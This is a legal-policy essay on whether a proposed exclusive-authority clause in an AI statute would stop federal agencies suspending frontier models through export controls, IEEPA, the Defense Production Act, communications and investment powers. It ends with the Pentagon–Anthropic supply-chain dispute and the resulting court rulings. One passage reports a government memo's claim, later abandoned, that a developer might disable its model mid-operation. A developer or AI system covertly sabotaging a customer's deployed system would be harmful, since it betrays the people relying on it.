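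The federal appeals court in Washington threw out the fine in *Hunter v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2013). Judge David Tatel first considered whether the CFTC's exclusive power covered manipulation. FERC argued that it covered only the day-to-day running of the futures market. Tatel found no such limit in the text, and Hunter's scheme consisted of futures trades. FERC's theory would also have let any agency that polices the price of a commodity police futures trading in it, which would have left little of the CFTC's exclusive power.

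The remaining question was whether the 2005 statute had impliedly repealed part of the 1974 one. Tatel held that it had not, because both statutes could still operate if FERC punished manipulation only outside the futures markets. He did not defer to either agency's view of how the statutes fit together. A judge in an AI case would not have to accept Commerce's view either, especially since the Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024.

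*Hunter* is a weaker precedent for a frontier developer than it first appears. The exclusive power in that case was three decades older than the competing power, so the presumption against implied repeal protected it. An AI clause passed in 2027 would be newer than the powers it was meant to displace, so the presumption would protect those powers instead.

FERC had cited *Strobl v. New York Mercantile Exchange*, a 1985 case in which another appeals court allowed a trader to bring an antitrust claim over the manipulation of potato futures, despite the CFTC's exclusive jurisdiction. Tatel replied that the antitrust laws were older than the exclusivity provision, which reversed the analysis. The provision therefore prevailed over a newer statute in FERC's case but did not displace an older one in *Strobl*. The sequence of statutes in *Strobl* is closer to the AI problem, although that case was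 a private lawsuit rather than an order from a rival agency.

The part of *Hunter* about the scope of the exclusive power is more useful to a developer. FERC had described futures trades as gas-market manipulation, but the court looked at what Hunter had actually done. Commerce might similarly describe the suspension of a model as an export control. The court also accepted that exclusive power has limits. In an earlier case, it had let the Federal Trade Commission investigate a company that sold courses on futures trading, because a course is not a futures transaction. An order about misleading advertisements for a model would probably fall outside an AI clause for the same reason.

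Hunter also had the support of a federal agency. A developer probably would not have that support, because Commerce would hold both the new power and the older one, and after *Slaughter* the President has much more control over any commission that might disagree.

His victory did not end the CFTC's own case against him, which had been on hold in New York while the appeals court decided, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2013). He settled that case in 2014 for $750,000. Similarly, a developer that defeated an export letter could still face a petition in court. Akin Gump's *FERC CFTC Memoranda of Understanding Finalized Three Years Late* reports that the two commissions continued to disagree about schemes that cross both markets.

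### An exclusive procedure in immigration law

The provision in *Hunter* gave one agency exclusive authority over a subject. An AI clause would also make one procedure exclusive, much as a provision of immigration law does. A hearing before an immigration judge is the "sole and exclusive procedure" for removing a foreigner from the United States, unless the immigration statute itself specifies another. Congress has specified a faster procedure for certain people without valid papers.

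In January 2025 President Trump declared an invasion at the southern border and suspended entry there. Immigration officials then began using new summary procedures to remove people already in the country, without letting them apply for asylum. The government relied mainly on a section of the immigration statute that lets the President suspend "the entry" of foreigners.

The appeals court in Washington held the new procedures unlawful in *Refugee and Immigrant Center for Education and Legal Services v. Mullin* (2026). Judge Michelle Childs reasoned that a power to keep people out does not include a power to remove them through a different procedure. Presidents had used the entry power at least 90 times in four decades, but never for removals. The Supreme Court agreed in November to review the decision. It will likely hear argument in spring 2027, according to the ACLU's *Supreme Court to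 Hear Challenge to Trump Proclamation Eliminating Asylum* (2026).

The same appeals court had reached a different result in 2022, in *Huisha-Huisha v. Mayorkas*. During the Covid pandemic, officials used a 1944 public-health law, which lets the government stop people from bringing in disease, to expel migrants without the usual removal procedures. The court thought this was probably lawful. Childs explained in 2026 that the health law was a separate statute with a different aim, and that it used the word "introduction" where the immigration statute used "entry".

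The "sole and exclusive" wording therefore controlled a power in the same statute but not one in a different statute. This puts developers at a disadvantage, because the powers that officials would use against a model are all in other statutes, with aims such as controlling exports or buying safely for the government. In 2022, however, the court enforced the immigration statute's rule against sending people to countries where they would face persecution. That rule directly prohibited a result, whichever power officials used. A drafter who wants an AI clause to reach other statutes should probably copy that form by stating what officials may not do, instead of only calling a procedure exclusive.

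### If Congress leaves the question open

If the exclusive-authority clause is weak or missing, a developer can still ask the court to infer that Congress barred the executive from using older statutes against it. The best precedent for this argument is *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000). In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration had decided that nicotine was a drug and issued rules to keep cigarettes away from children. No statute expressly excluded tobacco from the agency's power, but the Supreme Court held 5–4 that Congress had implicitly excluded it.

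The majority reasoned that the food and drug law would have required the agency to ban cigarettes, given how dangerous the agency had found them to be. Yet since 1965 Congress had passed six tobacco statutes, all of which were written on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The agency had also told Congress for decades that it had no power to regulate tobacco, and Congress did not grant it that power until 2009.

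The government's best precedent is *POM Wonderful LLC v. Coca-Cola Co.* (2014). POM, which sells pomegranate juice, sued Coca-Cola over a "pomegranate blueberry" drink that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. It relied on a federal statute that lets companies sue competitors for misleading descriptions. Coca-Cola replied that federal food-labelling law governed the label, and the lower courts agreed. The Supreme Court reversed because neither statute forbade or limited such a suit and the two complemented each other. Labelling law protects consumers' health and safety, while the other statute protects businesses from unfair competition.

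The juice case fits most AI orders better. Commerce can require a licence for certain foreign users and also petition a court about domestic dangers, and using one power does not undermine the other. The tobacco case would help a developer more if Commerce used an older statute to withdraw a model from everyone without the proof that the new act required, because such an order would make the new procedure almost redundant.

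An express preemption provision could weaken a developer's argument that an AI act bars other federal action. In *POM*, the Court noted that Congress had displaced some state labelling laws but no other federal ones, and took this as a sign that Congress meant to keep the other federal laws in force. If an AI act expressly displaced state laws but did not mention older federal powers, the government could likewise argue that Congress meant to keep those powers.

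### What a later Congress can do

Congress cannot prevent a later Congress from repealing a statute. Nor can it require a later Congress to use particular words, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). The case involved an 1871 statute under which a new law reduces the penalty for a crime committed before it passed only if it does so expressly. In 2010, Congress reduced the penalties for crack cocaine without stating whether the change covered people who had committed their crimes but were still awaiting sentence.

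The Supreme Court held 5–4 that it did. The 1871 statute could not override what a later Congress had decided "either expressly or by necessary implication". Justice Antonin Scalia had made the same point in 2005, writing that a later statute governs even if it lacks a "magical password" that an earlier one demanded. The passage is quoted on Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*.

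An AI act might bar later laws from creating another way to suspend a model unless they refer to the act by name. FISA has similarly required "an express statutory authorization" since 2008. A court might treat such a provision as evidence of how Congress usually writes, but could not use it to override a later statute whose meaning was plain.

Congress passes a defence authorisation bill every year, and members often attach measures on other subjects to it. Suppose one of these bills lets the Secretary of War "order a developer to suspend any frontier model that endangers military networks". That provision would allow executive action that the AI act's exclusive-authority clause had barred, even if nobody in Congress remembered that clause.

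The result would probably be different if the bill only authorized the Secretary to "take appropriate measures against threats to military networks". The Secretary could take many such measures without suspending a model, so a court could apply both statutes, as in *Hunter*. The court would then presume that the newer, vaguer law left the exclusive-authority clause intact, although the same presumption weakens the clause against older laws.

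### Three wordings

Two orders make a useful test. In one, the Commerce Secretary uses a broadly worded older statute to withdraw a model from all American customers because it could help someone make a biological weapon. In the other, he repeats the June letter and requires a licence before any foreigner may use the model. Assume that he has not gone to court and that the older statutes, read alone, would support both orders. The weakest of three invented clauses reads:

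> "The Secretary shall have exclusive authority to petition a district court for the suspension of a frontier model."

The licence requirement almost certainly stands, and the withdrawal order probably does too. The word "exclusive" settles only who may file a petition, so the clause does not conflict with a power to act without one. The developer could still cite the tobacco case against the withdrawal order, but it would be asking the court to supply a prohibition that Congress had not written. A stronger clause describes the procedure itself as exclusive:

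> "A petition under this section is the sole and exclusive procedure by which the United States may suspend a frontier model on the ground of catastrophic risk."

The withdrawal order probably falls. It does exactly what the clause reserves for a petition, for the reason the clause names, and the AI act is more specific than the older statute. The licence requirement probably stands. It is not in form a suspension, and its stated ground, foreign military intelligence, is not obviously a catastrophic risk. The government could also cite *Huisha-Huisha* to argue that export law is a separate statute with its own purpose. The strongest clause tries to answer each of these points:

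> "Notwithstanding any other provision of law, including the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, no officer or agency of the United States, including the President, may order the withdrawal of a frontier model, or require a licence for access to one, because of any danger arising from its capabilities, except by petition under this section."

Courts should strike down both orders unless the President can show that one of them rests on a constitutional power that belongs to him alone. Congress has named the export statute, forbidden the licence requirement and covered the reason for imposing it, so a judge would have little room to reconcile the two laws. The government might still argue that its real concern was a particular customer rather than the model's capabilities, but that would be hard to defend when the order covers every foreigner.

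Read literally, though, the clause might also stop Commerce from requiring a licence before a developer transferred the model's weights to a foreign army. Congress would probably not pass it without an exception for such cases, and the government's lawyers would then try to argue that the exception covered any future letter like the one from June.

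## Which emergency and national-security powers would the clause displace?

A clause that only bars officials from "suspending" a frontier model would displace fewer emergency and national-security powers than its supporters might hope. Most of these powers control something other than the model, such as an export, a payment, a supply contract or a share purchase. Officials can use several of them to make a model unavailable without ordering anyone to suspend it. Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to a shutdown power, but a President could use it against a developer only in extreme circumstances and on a strained reading.

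To compare the powers, suppose the clause bars every federal official, including the President, from suspending a frontier model except by petitioning a court. The clause does not define "suspend" and has no other exceptions.

### Export controls

Officials have already used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 against a frontier developer. The act has no expiry date, and the Commerce Department can use it without a declared emergency. In June Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence, which fitted the facts badly. A case about biological weapons would be easier because, as Just Security notes, Commerce can also send an is-informed letter about an activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. If tests showed that a model could help someone make such a weapon, that ground would at least fit the danger.

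The clause probably would not displace an ordinary export licence requirement, because such a requirement is not formally a suspension. Even if Commerce refuses every application, the model stays on sale in the United States unless the developer cannot separate its domestic customers from its foreign ones.

Commerce can also issue a temporary denial order, a harsher measure that suspends a company's export privileges for up to 180 days, without warning, if needed to prevent an imminent violation of the export rules. The order would suspend the company's privileges rather than its model. The practical effect might be the same for a developer with mostly foreign customers, but a court interpreting the clause would have to distinguish between the two.

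If the clause named only the 2018 export statute, a President could try to restrict exports of frontier models under IEEPA, the emergency-powers statute, instead. The previous export statute lapsed in August 2001, and Congress did not replace it until 2018. In the meantime, Presidents kept the export rules in force by declaring an emergency and relying on IEEPA.

### IEEPA and the subjects Congress took out of it

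Under IEEPA, the President can block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has "any interest". The Treasury, which runs most sanctions, treats a contract for services as property, so the President can prohibit a foreign customer's subscription. Harvard Law Review points out that the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services. A President could probably bar a developer from serving named people or a whole country. Anyone who wilfully breaks such an order risks up to 20 years in prison.

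Using IEEPA against a developer's American customers is much harder, though the government has one helpful precedent. In *Global Relief Foundation v. O'Neill* (2002), an Illinois charity argued that the Treasury could not freeze its assets because an American corporation owned them. A federal appeals court disagreed, holding that foreigners had an interest in money the charity held for their benefit, even though they did not legally own it. The government might argue that foreign investors similarly have an interest in everything a frontier developer owns. But that reading would extend IEEPA to nearly every large American company, and a court would probably require a closer connection.

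The President might not have to declare a new emergency. In 2019, President Trump's Executive Order 13873 declared one over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information technology, and Presidents have renewed it since. Harvard Law Review considers whether that order could have supported the June restrictions and finds it a poor fit. The order was aimed at technology coming into the country, while the June letter dealt with technology going out. The order also asks agencies to identify which countries or persons are adversaries, but the letter covered citizens of Canada and the United Kingdom.

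IEEPA also shows how Congress can keep a subject out of an emergency power. The original 1977 act did not let the President regulate personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988 the Berman Amendment added an exemption for "informational materials", such as books and films. The Treasury read the exemption narrowly, so in 1994 Congress widened it to cover information in any format or medium. The President may not regulate such material "directly or indirectly", even in a properly declared emergency.

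President Trump ran into this exemption in August 2020, when he used IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Commerce then wrote rules to carry out his order. Starting in late September, they barred app stores from offering TikTok to new users or distributing updates. Starting on 12 November, they also barred American companies from hosting its data or carrying its traffic, which would have made the app unusable.

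TikTok sued in Washington, and Judge Carl Nichols blocked the app-store ban on 27 September, a few hours before it was due to start. The government argued that its target was business services, not users' videos. Nichols found that the ban would still restrict the flow of those videos, at least indirectly, so it probably exceeded the President's power. Three people who made their living from TikTok videos sued separately in Pennsylvania. In their case, *Marland v. Trump*, Judge Wendy Beetlestone blocked the restrictions due to start in November. She ruled on 30 October, also because of the exemption, and Nichols blocked the same restrictions in December.

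Both judges were ruling on preliminary injunctions, so they decided only that the challengers were likely to win. No appeals court reviewed their reasoning, because President Biden revoked the order in June 2021. Still, they had stopped a President from using a declared emergency to regulate a subject that Congress had exempted. Congress passed a separate statute in 2024 to force a sale of TikTok, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025.

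A frontier developer would like to rely on the same exemption, since a model's answers consist of text, code and images. The Treasury's regulations, however, exempt only material that was fully created and in existence at the time of the transaction, and a model generates each answer after the customer asks for it. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court accepted the Treasury's reading and upheld the conviction of a chemical engineer who had sold software and services to Iranian companies. Courts now give agencies' readings less weight than they did in 2011, so the question is open again. The developer would have a stronger claim to the exemption for the model's weights, which already exist, but it does not sell them.

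The exemption also does not protect exports that fell under certain national-security controls in an earlier export statute. Even if a court accepts that answers are informational materials, an IEEPA order might therefore still reach dangerous ones, such as working attack code, though a recipe for bread would probably be safe.

The Supreme Court's tariff decision, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), enforced a different sort of limit. Tariffs fell outside IEEPA because Congress had never included them, not because it had exempted them. In nearly fifty years, no earlier President had read the statute as granting a power to tax. The dissenters thought it odd that a President could ban all imports from a country but not charge a small duty on them.

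The decision would help a developer if a President tried to stretch IEEPA to cover American users. It would help less against a ban on foreign users, because the statute includes both "prohibit" and "exportation". A company may also gain little when a court closes off a single power. On the day of the ruling, Trump announced a new 10% tariff on most imports under a 1974 trade statute, which allows such tariffs for 150 days. Similarly, a developer that won an IEEPA case might face an export letter the same day.

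The hypothetical clause would clearly displace an IEEPA order to switch a model off everywhere, but probably not sanctions against particular customers or countries. A ban on all foreign users raises the same problem as the June letter.

### Technology with foreign links

Commerce has also written rules to carry out the 2019 emergency order. They let the department review dealings in information technology designed or supplied by a company under the control or jurisdiction of a foreign adversary, and block any that it finds to pose an undue or unacceptable risk. The adversaries on Commerce's list include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

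Commerce has used these rules to remove software from the whole American market. In June 2024 it banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, from selling its products in the United States. Kaspersky also had to stop updating copies Americans had already installed, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates.

Commerce could not easily do the same to an American developer that trained its own model, because Commerce would need a foreign link in the supply of the technology, and foreign customers alone would not provide one. An American company that built its model on weights from a Chinese laboratory would be much more exposed to such action.

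The invented clause would probably cover a Kaspersky-style ban on a frontier model, because such a ban would make it unlawful for anyone to supply the model to Americans. If the clause protected every frontier model, wherever its developer was based, Commerce would need a court's permission to ban a model made by a company that answers to the Chinese government. Congress could avoid this by limiting the clause to developers that no foreign adversary controls. The informational-materials exemption would still be a separate obstacle to a ban, since Commerce's rules are based on IEEPA.

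### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to supply the war in Korea. The government threatened a frontier developer with it in 2026, though officials mostly use it to make companies produce things, so its relevance to taking a model offline is not obvious.

In February the Pentagon gave Anthropic a deadline to let the armed forces use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected in particular to its use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The day before the deadline, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reported that officials said they might invoke the Defense Production Act to get that access. Anthropic did not agree, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk instead of invoking the act.

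Under Title I of the act, the President can require a company to accept a defence contract and to perform it before its other work. He delegates this power to several departments. It might not have given the Pentagon what it wanted. Commerce's rules let a company refuse an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the item. Anthropic could have said that its limits on use were regular terms of sale, and that a Claude without them was a product it did not sell. The Pentagon could have replied that it wanted the same model under different contract terms. Commerce could also rewrite these exceptions, since they come from its regulations, not the act.

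The clause would not stop an order that makes a developer supply a model, because such an order does not suspend the model. Congress would need a separate provision to prevent the government from forcing a developer to remove its safeguards, which some people may consider the greater danger.

The public could still lose access to a model indirectly, because Title I of the act also lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. If he reserved most of a developer's computing power for military work, the developer might have to turn away ordinary customers or withdraw its largest model. But before he can control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that it is scarce and essential to defence. He also cannot use the act to take over a data centre outright, because Congress let the power to requisition property expire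 in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes.

Presidents have read "national defense" broadly. In October 2026 the Energy Department put $42 million of the act's funds towards a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). The department justified this with a presidential finding in April that natural gas capacity was critical to defence operations. The project involved a payment rather than a command, but a President who can connect a New York pipeline with national defence could easily do the same for a cluster of AI chips.

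The government has also used the act to demand information. An October 2023 order by President Biden relied on it to make developers of the largest models report their training plans and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The invented clause would leave this power in place. That seems sensible, because Commerce could hardly prepare a court petition without knowing what a model can do.

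The Defense Production Act was in force in early December 2026 but close to expiring. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times, usually for a limited period. It lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025. It was next due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) would move that date to 11 December. The American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* lists the act among the laws the stopgap funding bill would extend, and President Trump signed that bill on 2 September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. A separate House bill would renew the act for five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

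A developer that already held a priority contract might have to keep filling orders during a lapse in the Defense Production Act. Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that agencies cannot sign new priority contracts during a lapse, but can arguably still place priority orders under contracts they signed earlier. An AI bill meant to displace these powers should therefore include a clause that does so, rather than rely on the act's expiry date.

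### Section 706 and the wires

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the President two powers that could matter here. After proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or some other national emergency, he may close radio stations or take them over. He may close "any facility or station for wire communication", or let a department run it, only after proclaiming a war or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added the wire power in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, with telephones and telegraphs in mind.

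The government could argue that the power now covers a data centre, because people reach a frontier model through cables and the act's definition of wire communication includes the equipment and services that go with a transmission. A developer would reply that its servers compute answers rather than carry messages between other people, and that the cables only deliver those answers. On the government's reading, almost any business with a website runs a wire communication facility. After *Learning Resources*, a court would probably be reluctant to find so much power in an old phrase that Presidents have not used this way.

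The President might have a stronger case if he ordered a network operator to disconnect the developer's data centre, because the operator's cables are plainly wire facilities and he would not need to show that the servers are too. The order would still require a war or a real threat of one, and he would have to explain why closing those particular cables served national defence.

The clause would apply to either order if the order's purpose was to stop the model. It would not apply to a wartime closure of a region's whole network, even though that would also cut off access to models there. During an attack, the President might also claim constitutional authority to act despite the clause.

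Members of Congress have tried to limit section 706 before. In 2010, critics accused a Senate cybersecurity bill of giving the President an "internet kill switch". Its sponsors answered that section 706 already gave him a broader power than their bill would. When they introduced a new version in 2011, they added a provision barring the President and all other federal officials from shutting down the internet, notwithstanding section 706. Congress never passed the bill, but the provision is a useful model for drafters of AI legislation because it named both the President and the older statute. Its weakness was that an official could still disconnect many people without shutting down "the Internet".

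### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. It can also review some minority investments, including those that give a foreigner access to important technical information. The President may "suspend or prohibit" a transaction if there is credible evidence that the foreign investor might harm national security and other laws do not adequately address the danger. He can also order an investor to sell a stake it has already bought.

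The power over foreign investment appears in the Defense Production Act but does not expire with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* explains. It requires a foreign investor but no declared emergency. Many frontier developers have foreign investors because training a large model costs so much that they have raised money from funds worldwide.

The statute lets the President "suspend" an investment, but a developer that loses an investor can normally go on selling its model, so the clause would not apply. The clause might apply to a condition on an investment. The committee can approve an investment on terms that reduce the risk, and it could insist that the developer not release a model until the investor had given up its access to the weights. A developer that accepted such a term would find it hard to complain later that the term was a suspension.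 The complaint would be much stronger if the government imposed the term against the developer's will.

### An export order that closes the whole service

The hardest case for the clause is a repeat of the June letter, which required a licence only for foreign access but led Anthropic to shut out every customer. Bullock describes the letter as practically a mandate to revoke public access entirely. The clause would apply to such an order if a court looked at its effect, but not if the court looked only at its form.

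The government's lawyers would first argue that, in the ordinary sense of the word, an official "suspends" a model by ordering the developer to stop offering it, which a licence requirement does not do. They would add that Congress expressly forbade indirect regulation in IEEPA and could have done the same in this clause. A court would also hesitate to read the word "suspend" alone as repealing part of the export statute, because courts usually try to give effect to both statutes.

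They could also argue, on practical grounds, that a test based on an order's effects would let the developer determine whether the order was lawful. A company that disliked a licence requirement could decline to check its customers' nationality, close the service and then announce that the government had suspended its model. Companies that knew less about their customers would therefore have more legal protection, and officials could not know whether an order was lawful until they saw how the company responded.

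Courts sometimes read limits on government this literally. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department ordered a six-month halt to most deepwater drilling. A federal judge in New Orleans blocked the order. About three weeks later, the department withdrew it and issued another with nearly the same scope and end date. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him by two votes to one in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar* (2012), because his injunction had forbidden only the first order. Contempt requires the breach of a very clear command, so the case does not establish how courts should read a statute. But it shows that an official can sometimes avoid a prohibition by issuing a new order with the same effect.

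The developer would answer that a clause that depends on an order's form protects nobody, because any competent government lawyer would avoid the word "suspend". *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012) concerned a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules for how slaughterhouses operate. California banned the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that a rule about sales was not a rule about slaughterhouses. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because otherwise a state could control everything a slaughterhouse did by framing each rule as a ban on sales. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a government that framed each suspension as a licence requirement.

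The TikTok rulings also help the developer, though less than they seem to. Judges Nichols and Beetlestone looked beyond the business services that Commerce had listed and considered what would happen to the videos. But they were applying a statute that expressly forbids indirect regulation. *National Meat* also depended on a broadly worded provision, and it concerned a state rather than another part of the federal government, so the Court did not have to consider whether its reading would repeal an act of Congress.

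If the word "suspend" were its only guide, a court would probably start with the form of the order. It would uphold a licence requirement that a reasonably well-run developer could obey while still serving Americans, but it would give more weight to the order's effects if no developer could have done so. A company would have no time to build a nationality check if the order took effect on a Friday evening without notice, regardless of what records it should have kept. With sixty days' notice it would have time, so shutting down on the sixty-first day would look like a choice.

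By that reasoning, if the June case were repeated, the government would have the better argument about the text, while the developer would have the better facts. Commerce may not have known on 12 June that its letter would shut out Americans, but it knew by the next morning and kept the requirement in place for more than two weeks. A judge inclined to look at effects could treat those weeks as a suspension even if the first evening was not. The outcome would be uncertain enough that neither side should want to rely on the word alone.

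Congress could settle the question by adding "directly or indirectly", as it did in IEEPA. Those words would cover the June letter, but they would also cover too much else, as would any test based on effects alone. Under a narrower test, the clause would bar an order only if the developer could not reasonably comply without withdrawing the model from people the order did not cover. This would leave most sanctions and licence requirements in place. It would also force Commerce to allow time for compliance or go to court, and judges could apply the test using evidence about the company's systems instead of guessing at officials' motives.

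### Warrants, consumer protection and nuclear secrets

The federal government can take a model offline using some powers that were not designed for dangerous technology. A clause limited to catastrophic risk would probably leave those powers in place, and most legislators would want it to.

Criminal investigators can seize a company's servers with a warrant. In January 2012 the Justice Department charged the operators of Megaupload, a file-sharing site, with copyright crimes and seized its web addresses. The site went offline immediately, long before any trial, and more than 100 million registered users lost access. An investigation of a frontier developer for fraud or sanctions violations could do similar damage. A judge has to approve a warrant, but considers only whether there is probable cause to believe that a search will turn up evidence of a crime, not the model's danger or its value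 to the public.

Consumer-protection law can lead to the deletion of a model, which is more permanent than a suspension. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about facial recognition. The settlement required the company to delete the models it had developed with users' photographs. If a frontier developer had trained its main model on deceptively obtained data, the commission could seek the same remedy. The invented clause is not limited to particular grounds, so the developer could argue that it covers deletion as the most complete form of suspension.

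It is harder to decide whether the clause should displace the government's power over nuclear secrets, because the ground for using that power is catastrophic risk. The Atomic Energy Act restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, and lets the Attorney General ask a court to stop its disclosure. In 1979 the government obtained an order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. If a model gave customers restricted weapon designs, the Attorney General could seek an order against those answers, and a developer that could not filter them out might have to withdraw the model. The reasons for an exclusive-authority clause are weak here because a judge would already be involved. The drafter would still have to write an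 exception, since the Attorney General would not be using the procedure in the AI act.

The table applies the invented clause to each power. The last column assumes that a court starts with the form of an order.

| Power | What officials could do to a developer | What they need first | Would a bar on "suspending" a model reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Export Control Reform Act** | Require a licence for foreign access, or deny the company's export privileges | A finding of risk, or of an imminent violation for a denial order | Probably not, unless the developer could comply only by shutting down completely |
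| **IEEPA** | Prohibit dealings with foreign customers | A declared emergency over a threat that comes mainly from abroad | Not for sanctions on particular people or countries; uncertain for a ban on all foreigners |
| **Commerce technology rules** | Ban a product from the American market | A link to a foreign adversary and a finding of undue or unacceptable risk | Probably, if the banned product is the model |
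| **Defense Production Act** | Put military orders first, allocate computing power or demand information | A national-defence need; the act was due to expire on 11 December 2026 | No, even if military work crowds out the public |
| **Communications Act, section 706** | Close or take over wire facilities | A proclaimed war or threat of war | Yes, if the purpose is to stop the model |
| **Foreign-investment review** | Block an investment, force a sale or set conditions | A foreign investor who might harm national security | No, except for an imposed condition that keeps the model offline |
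| **Criminal search and seizure** | Take servers and data | A warrant based on probable cause | Possibly on a literal reading; not if the clause covers only catastrophic risk |
| **Consumer-protection law** | Stop a deceptive practice or seek deletion of a model | An unfair or deceptive practice | Yes for an order to withdraw or delete the model; not if the clause covers only catastrophic risk |
| **Atomic Energy Act** | Seek a court order against disclosing weapon designs | Restricted nuclear information in the model's answers | Only if the order stops the whole model |

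## Could the government still act as a customer or by informal pressure?

Yes, a clause that bars officials from suspending a model would still let them stop buying it or ask its developer to withhold it. Neither action is normally a blocking order, so officials would not have to go to court first. In early 2026, for example, the Pentagon tried to cut Anthropic off from the federal government and every company that supplies the military, while its models stayed on sale to everyone else.

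### From a contract dispute to a boycott

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. It could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing those limits, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

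Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who set the February deadline, warned that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not accept the Pentagon's term. Anthropic refused. On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designation followed on 3 March.

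Trump's directive concerned what agencies used. The designation kept Claude out of sensitive Pentagon systems, including as part of another contractor's product. Hegseth's post went much further. Read literally, it barred a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude to write its advertisements.

Agencies began to comply within hours. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about doing business with it, and the company estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

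The clause discussed in the last section, which bars officials from "suspending" a model, probably would not have covered any of this, because nobody ordered Anthropic to withdraw anything. But the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, used the same verb when it announced that its shared AI platform would "suspend availability of all Anthropic models immediately". Anthropic's draft bill would reportedly forbid other agencies to suspend a model's "deployment", and an agency that removes a model from its own computers could be said to have done that. A court would almost certainly reject that reading, since it would prevent federal agencies from ever dropping a model they had started using, and a drafter could rule it out in a few words.

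### Two statutes, two rulings

Hegseth relied on two purchasing statutes. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, after a 2010 committee report on attacks on military networks. It lets the Secretary exclude a supplier if an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear challenges under the 2018 act, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

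In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that section 3252 covers covert sabotage, not a supplier's open refusal of a contract term.

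The government's evidence was thin. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later stopped defending that claim, and nobody disputed that Anthropic has no access to its models once the Pentagon has installed them. The day after the designation, the official who wrote the memorandum emailed Anthropic about a new contract and said "we are very close here". The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on contractors.

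Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that the President lacked the power to tell every agency to stop using its products. This bears directly on exclusive-authority clauses. Lin ruled against Trump's directive because of his reasons for issuing it and the lack of notice. A later President who gave notice and had a well-documented security reason might be able to issue much the same directive. Lin's order also left agencies free to end their contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

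The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the 2018 act. On 25 September it upheld Claude's exclusion by two votes to one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority reasoned that Anthropic can "manipulate" how Claude works because it shapes the model's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety was protected speech but found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

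Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She concluded from nearby words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", that "manipulate" means deliberate, deceptive subversion. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Henderson's reading seems the better one. The majority took "manipulate" to mean roughly "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains, and every software company does that whenever it updates its product. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case, but this worry is sound. The majority's best textual point is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older statute says "adversary". That widens the group of people who can pose a risk, but it does not obviously change what they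 have to do to pose one.

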